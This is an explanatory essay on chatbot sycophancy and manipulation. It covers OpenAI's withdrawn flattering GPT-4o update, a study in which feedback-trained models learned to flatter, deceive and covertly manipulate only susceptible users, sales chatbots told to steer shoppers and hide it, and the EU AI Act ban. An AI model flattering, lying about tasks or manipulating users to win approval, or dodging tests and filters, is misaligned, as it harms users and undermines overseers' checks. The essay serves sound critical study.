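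The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

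OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had liked it, and finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was misbehaving. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

People liked HH in the trial and hated it a few days later. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have resembled the trial group. People may also enjoy compliments at first and tire of them with repetition, much as the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their lead over a month.

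OpenAI went back to a late-March model, known as GG, that also flattered users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much flattery contributed to the others.

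### Models trained on simulated approval

About five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that training on users' ratings could produce behaviour much worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users whose reactions came from other language models. They labelled the best-received conversations good and the worst-received bad, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process.

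They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about an error they couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or put them off the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having a good time after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
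| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models also developed it, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

In real life, most people who tell a therapist that they are tempted by drugs probably don't want encouragement. So the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and as few as 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to use details of users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sensible advice to everyone else.

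This happens because the model is rewarded for users' approval. If 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, a model that encourages everyone loses the approval of the other 980, and one that is sensible with everyone loses the approval of the 20. Only a model that treats the two groups differently can please all 1,000.

This also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, someone who reads fifty at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no harmful ones. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original, probably because the test questions didn't contain the details that triggered the harmful behaviour.

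The researchers tried two main safeguards. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought it had fixed the problem.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to manipulate people more subtly. It stopped lying about bookings, which users would have discovered at the airport, and learned to talk them out of travelling. One of the researchers' examples is "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This could be honest advice, so the filter didn't remove it.

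At least when the harm was obvious, reading the training conversations afterwards detected it better than the standard tests did, but only the developer has those conversations.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers admit that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The models were also small and now old. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training does. It also suggests OpenAI was lucky that HH flattered nearly everybody, because people complained within a day or two. If HH had flattered only one user in fifty, and those users had enjoyed it, there might have been very few complaints.

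### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

Later experiments with real people support the idea that approval is a poor guide to good advice. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford. Participants found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right in a dispute, and less willing to apologise.

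Participants were only stating their intentions, and some may have apologised anyway. But the result suggests a harm that wouldn't show up in users' ratings. For example, a man may press thumbs-up when a chatbot takes his side in a quarrel with his sister, who can't rate the answer.

OpenAI's newer models seem to flatter people less. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A team at MIT found that it handled conversations about feeling addicted to chatbots less well than those about other mental health crises.

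Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". Someone who picks a friendly chatbot knows more about why it is being nice to her than someone who got HH overnight, so her choice is better evidence of what she wants. But she still doesn't know how the company decided what "friendly" would mean.

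### What the developers forbid

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This rules out treating a long session as a success in itself, a commitment most video apps don't make.

But the company also wrote that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A student may come back every day because the chatbot explains calculus well, but people also return to things they crave. HH had done well on daily returns in April. Outsiders can't check the promise about time spent, because they don't see which numbers the company uses to choose between versions.

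OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue goals of their own, including "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI. For example, if a user with little money asks about upgrading and the free plan would do, the chatbot should say so. Neither users nor developers can override this rule. The document also forbids sycophancy, but only by default, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models could override that rule with an explicit instruction to flatter.

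Outsiders can check some of this by asking the chatbot about its paid plans or showing it a bad poem. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside evaluation of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as an example of a model failing to do so. OpenAI has since released its own tests, and reported in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models have followed the Model Spec more closely over time.

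It is harder to check what the company optimises for. In the same 2026 article, OpenAI says the first rule is also a commitment about its own intentions, which are to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It acknowledges that such commitments go beyond what anyone can measure directly in a model's behaviour. Because the commitment excludes only "non-beneficial" time, the company also gets to decide which time benefits users. A model could follow the rule against pursuing revenue and still behave in ways the company selected because they brought people back.

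Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, comes closest to addressing craving. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that people return to such friends for the value they provide, not out of "compulsion". Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive use or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming may not be.

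This is close to Frankfurt's test and has the same difficulty with the man who is proud of his daily word game. An outsider could test how Claude answers a goodbye, or whether it encourages a lonely user to see his friends. But she couldn't learn from the replies whether its regular users come back out of compulsion, and would need something like Kirk and colleagues' trial to find out. The passage also covers Claude's conduct but not the measurements Anthropic uses to choose between versions of it.

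Google DeepMind has focused on more dangerous manipulation. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks, has covered models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework mainly commits the company to act when a model becomes dangerously good at manipulation, rather than banning manipulation itself. It would probably not cover a chatbot that made millions of people slightly too fond of it.

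The company's 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tests how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether the people who talk to it change their beliefs or behaviour. Both measurements matter because a model might often try to manipulate people but rarely succeed. An outside team could run similar experiments on any public model if it could afford to recruit enough people. However, testing whether a model can change someone's mind in a single study is little help in predicting whether people will want to talk to it every night.

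### Influence selected because it worked

The April update suggests judging a chatbot's influence by its origin. The influence is suspect if a company or its training software selected it because it raised use or approval, regardless of what anyone intended.

This avoids a problem for several philosophical accounts, which can't easily recognise manipulation without intent. It also doesn't require waiting until users have been hurt. And it explains what was wrong with HH better than objecting to compliments does, since a compliment can be sincere and deserved. The trouble was that the model praised people because praise had earned a high score, and it would have praised the café idea whether or not it was good.

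The test has to cover how a company chooses between models as well as the training reward. In the published accounts, thumbs-up ratings shaped HH during training, and return visits were one reason OpenAI chose it over the other candidates. A company could therefore remove the ratings from training and still select for return visits, like the engineer who tested forty recommenders and kept the one with the most active users.

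One objection is that people also use a product more when it is good. A chatbot that explains tax forms clearly will get more approval than one that explains them badly, and its makers would be foolish to ignore that. Restaurants similarly drop dishes that nobody orders twice. If selecting for approval were enough to make a product suspect, nearly everything people like would be too.

That is true, but "suspect" can mean only that the product needs a check that played no part in the selection. Suppose a company tries ten changes to its chatbot. Two make the answers more accurate, three make them more flattering, and all five raise approval by the same amount. The other five do nothing. If the company keeps whatever raises approval, it will keep all five, and it can't use approval to find out which three to remove. It could instead check whether the tax office accepted the forms, or ask users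 a month later whether the advice was good.

The need for such a check also depends on what people can see when they approve. A diner's return is decent evidence that the soup is good because she has tasted it, but towns still send inspectors because she can't see the kitchen. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' experiment approved of their bookings because they couldn't see the error. A chatbot can also treat each user differently, so the satisfied majority may not know what it says to the rest.

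OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with compliments that people tire of and advice that turns out badly within a few weeks, but it won't help with influence that leaves people content. The word-game player would give his app a high rating every month for a year, so a system trained on his ratings would learn to influence other people in the same way.

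The test misses manipulation that nobody selected from data, such as a false countdown that a designer copied from another app without ever measuring whether it worked. The test could also be stretched to make every surviving product suspect, because markets favour companies whose customers come back. It seems sensible to apply it only where a company or its software compared alternatives and kept the one with more use or approval.

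The larger practical problem is that a reply doesn't show why a model gave it. A model may flatter someone because its training rewarded flattery, or because it learned from a lot of polite human writing. The public knows how HH came about only because OpenAI published an explanation and reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. A regulator could require companies to keep a record for each release, listing the reward signals, the measurements used to choose between candidates and any objections from testers. An inspector reading HH's record would have found both the higher daily returns and the tone team's doubts.

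## Sales chatbots and the European ban on manipulative AI

A shop can tell its chatbot which products to push, in instructions that customers never see, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked for a chatbot that flattered people. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had people choose between two products and found that a chatbot could shift their preferences without their noticing. More recent experiments have used bigger choices and tested whether warnings help.

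### Chatbots with instructions to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways.

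| How the software promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

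Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Talking to a chatbot instead of searching had little effect by itself on how often readers picked sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them had a large one. All five models followed that instruction about equally well.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. But in most conversations that ended in a sponsored choice, the chatbot played down the alternatives, either by raising doubts about them or by describing them flatly. For example, it might call the sponsored thriller gripping and mention that another starts slowly. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so checking their statements one by one might reveal nothing wrong.

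An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. An assistant selling laptops might ask how much battery life matters, because the sponsored laptop has the best battery, and never ask about weight. The shopper answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the laptop that best fits her answers. She would have preferred a lighter one.

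Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, because the books cost $7.40 on average and most people in every group still preferred the dollar, so few of them can have been very attached to their choice. The chatbot also drew each sponsored book from the five that best matched the reader's request, so a reader it steered probably got a book nearly as suitable as the one she would otherwise have picked.

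The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. This is close to testing whether people still endorse a want after learning where it came from. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The share barely changed among people who had used the search page.

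Steering can do more harm when some of the options are bad. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with either a neutral chatbot or one with a hidden goal. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal chatbot and 28 per cent with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent). In the emotional problems, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

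A third chatbot had a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, but it did no better than the one with only the goal. A company therefore wouldn't need to know any psychology to build a manipulative chatbot. Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. On the financial problems, 13 per cent of those who used the chatbot with only the goal mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though nobody had asked them directly. Since no real money was at stake, people may have thought less carefully than they would about their own savings.

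### What a "Sponsored" label leaves out

In the book experiment, the chatbot's success rate fell only from 61 to 56 per cent with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the people who saw the labels took part two or three weeks after those who didn't. But even if the warning and labels caused the whole difference, more than half of the readers who knew the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them.

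The label probably failed because it identified the sponsored book but didn't show that the chatbot was making the others less appealing. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller can discount the praise for it, but she has no reason to discount a remark that another thriller starts slowly.

The results also suggest that a company would sell more by labelling sponsored products and persuading as hard as it can than by hiding its persuasion. The chatbot with labels got 56 per cent of readers to choose a sponsored book, while the one that hid its persuasion had to be less forceful and got only 41 per cent.

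More detailed warnings can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice on topics such as managing money from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards a harmful view. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and they could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden goal it served. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

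The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so the warnings may have worked partly by making it back off. A bigger problem is that the warnings came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use. When Smith and colleagues had another model look for tactics in the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. For now, only the company running a chatbot, which has the least reason to warn users, could provide warnings this accurate.

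### Profit from products that look better than they are

A platform can also exploit its customers through its choice of what to offer them, without arguing for anything. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. Each product is either good or bad, and customers find out which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while, as with a mobile game that has beautiful graphics and lets new players win early. The platform learns which products are glossy from the behaviour of similar customers, and customers don't realise that it knows this.

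Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A good app is worth $30 a month to a woman, and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all apps are good, a quarter are bad and disappoint her within a month, and a quarter are bad but glossy enough not to. She can't tell them apart at first, so she will pay up to $15 a month, which is what the platform charges. An app that hasn't disappointed her after a month is either good or glossy. Since good apps are twice as common as glossy ones, she will now pay up to $20 a month.

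Suppose the gloss lasts for years. If the platform knows no more than she does, she gets what she pays for on average. If it can recognise glossy apps, it will offer her one, because that app won't disappoint her and she will keep paying. In the first year she pays $235 ($15 in the first month and $20 in each of the next eleven) for an app worth nothing to her.

Now suppose the gloss wears off within the first month. She would soon quit a glossy app, so the platform steers her to one of the others, two thirds of which are good. Her first month is worth $20 on average and costs her $15, so the same knowledge that cost her $235 before now leaves her $5 better off on average.

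Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform's extra knowledge always raises its profits, but that customers gain when gloss is short-lived and lose when it lasts. More choice can increase those losses because the platform is more likely to have a glossy product to offer. If each app has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, a platform with ten apps has a 94 per cent chance of having at least one glossy app.

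The woman's tastes never change in this example. She wants a good app in both January and December, and she doesn't crave the one she has. The platform exploits her only by predicting which products will fool her, so a penalty on its recommender for shifting people's preferences would not apply.

The model assumes that the customer never draws conclusions from what the platform offers. If she fully understood what the platform knew, she could treat any surprising offer as a trick, and the platform's knowledge might become useless. Real customers are probably somewhere between these extremes. The model also includes only one platform and doesn't show how long real products stay glossy.

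Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the data that companies collect, telling users more about how companies use it, and helping new platforms to compete. But Makhdoumi warned in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* (Fuqua School of Business) that competition could make things worse, since several platforms might then exploit the same person's data. He also suggested limits on personalised recommendations.

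### The elements of the ban

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. **Purpose or effect.** Distorting people's behaviour is either the objective or the result.
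3. **Material distortion.** The influence is substantial enough that someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. **Impaired decision.** It does this by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision.
5. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explains how it interprets these conditions in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

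The word "effect" means that nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them highly during training. A flattering chatbot like the one OpenAI withdrew could therefore break the rule, if it also met the other conditions. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so it is broader than the philosophical view that manipulation has to be hidden.

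Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, but nobody has to show that it impaired an informed decision. The Commission thinks this provision can protect people who are temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt. It doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) might.

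One of the Commission's examples under Article 5(1)(b) comes close to engineered craving. In it, a game uses AI to learn how each child behaves and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards that lead to compulsive play. This could cause harm such as lost sleep and poor results at school. The harm doesn't have to be immediate, so a craving that builds over months could count.

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with reason to think a company has broken it can complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

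### What counts as lawful persuasion

According to the Commission, lawful persuasion means being open about the AI system's aims, giving people accurate and relevant information, and leaving them able to weigh it and decide freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so a charity's chatbot could describe a hungry child. Manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

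The Commission also treats it as evidence of persuasion if the person agreed to the influence, or if the company obeyed other laws, such as those on data protection. For example, it says that software that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language doesn't manipulate learners who know how it works and have freely chosen it.

Asking who benefits is less helpful for judging sales chatbots. In the book experiment, the sponsor would have made a sale and the reader got a decent book, even when the chatbot hid what it was doing. It seems better to judge a chatbot by whether it was open and accurate.

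### Three versions of a shopping assistant

Suppose a man asks a shop's chatbot for headphones costing about €60, and it sells him a €75 pair that is no better than those at €60. In the first version, the chatbot labels the headphones as sponsored and says that the shop earns more from them. In the second, it hides this and subtly criticises the other pairs. In the third, it also works out from his messages when he is tired and upset, and waits until then to make the offer.

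| Condition | Disclosed sponsorship | Hidden sponsorship | Offers timed to weak moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not, if its claims are accurate | Probably | Yes |
| Distorts his behaviour | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Impairs an informed decision | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm, if he overpays by €15 | No | No | No |
| Significant harm, if he takes a €9,000 loan he can't repay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

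The timed offers are the clearest case of manipulation. They closely resemble the Commission's example of a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Yet the ban doesn't cover any of the three assistants when they sell headphones, because overpaying by €15 isn't significant harm.

Small losses probably wouldn't count as significant harm under the ban, even if many customers suffered them. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". If a million customers each overpaid by €15, the shop would take an extra €15 million without significantly harming any one of them.

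If the assistant sells loans, the ban probably covers the hidden and timed versions. If the man is already deeply in debt and the assistant targets him for that reason, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. The disclosed version would probably count as lawful persuasion, although the labelled chatbot in the book experiment was nearly as influential as the unlabelled one. An authority could still argue that the man's decision wasn't informed. The Commission's definition of an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and a "Sponsored" label doesn't explain that.

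Article 5(1)(b) is the relevant provision for the fifteen-year-old who saw an advertisement for slimming tea after deleting a photograph, because of her age. Money wasted on the tea wouldn't count as significant harm, but an eating disorder would. The Commission also accepts that a harm too small to matter for most adults may be significant for a child.

Sales tactics that cause only small losses can still be illegal under EU consumer law, which forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. A shop that hid the sponsorship of its headphones might break consumer law without breaking the AI Act. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law.

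### Whether the ban is too narrow

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a June 2023 draft of the act for leaving its main terms undefined. The final act still doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, so companies have to rely on the Commission's non-binding explanations. The draft also protected people from systems that exploited their "personality traits", another term it left undefined. Lawmakers dropped the phrase, so an assistant that singles out impulsive shoppers falls outside Article 5(1)(b) unless those shoppers are vulnerable for one of the reasons the article lists.

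Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft covered distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences, and the final text has the same limit. An assistant might spend a year getting a man to care about always owning the newest headphones. It might never impair any one decision, but he would end up spending far more than he used to. The Commission partly answers this objection by including how people form opinions and beliefs in its account of impaired decisions. An authority would still have to show that the assistant had changed the man's tastes and that the change had led to significant harm.

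Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, warns that a therapeutic chatbot could worsen someone's depression over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. The AI Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm of this kind. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI protects them, and cites evidence that doing so can make them trust it more.

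The ban would also be hard to apply to the platform that offers glossy apps. The platform makes no false claims and only chooses which app to show, and a loss of $235 over a year may be too small to count as significant harm.

The best argument for a narrow ban is that the penalties are so severe. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations lead to the highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedom. Without the harm threshold, the same ban would apply to an assistant that oversold a pair of headphones and a chatbot that encouraged suicide. Companies might withdraw useful assistants because they couldn't guarantee that every recommendation would leave a customer's choice undistorted. The threshold also protects some influence that does people good. The Commission's example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people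 quit smoking, though some users might object if nobody had told them about the techniques.

This argument depends on consumer law dealing with the small losses, which is difficult when customers don't notice them. Fewer than one in four readers noticed any bias in the chatbot that openly tried to persuade them, and people don't complain about bias they haven't noticed. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions that companies give their chatbots. An inspector who read "promote these products" in those instructions would see the bias that most readers missed. But an assistant could also learn from sales data which products to praise, without any such instruction. To detect that, the inspector would have to give the same requests to a version trained without the sales data and compare the recommendations.
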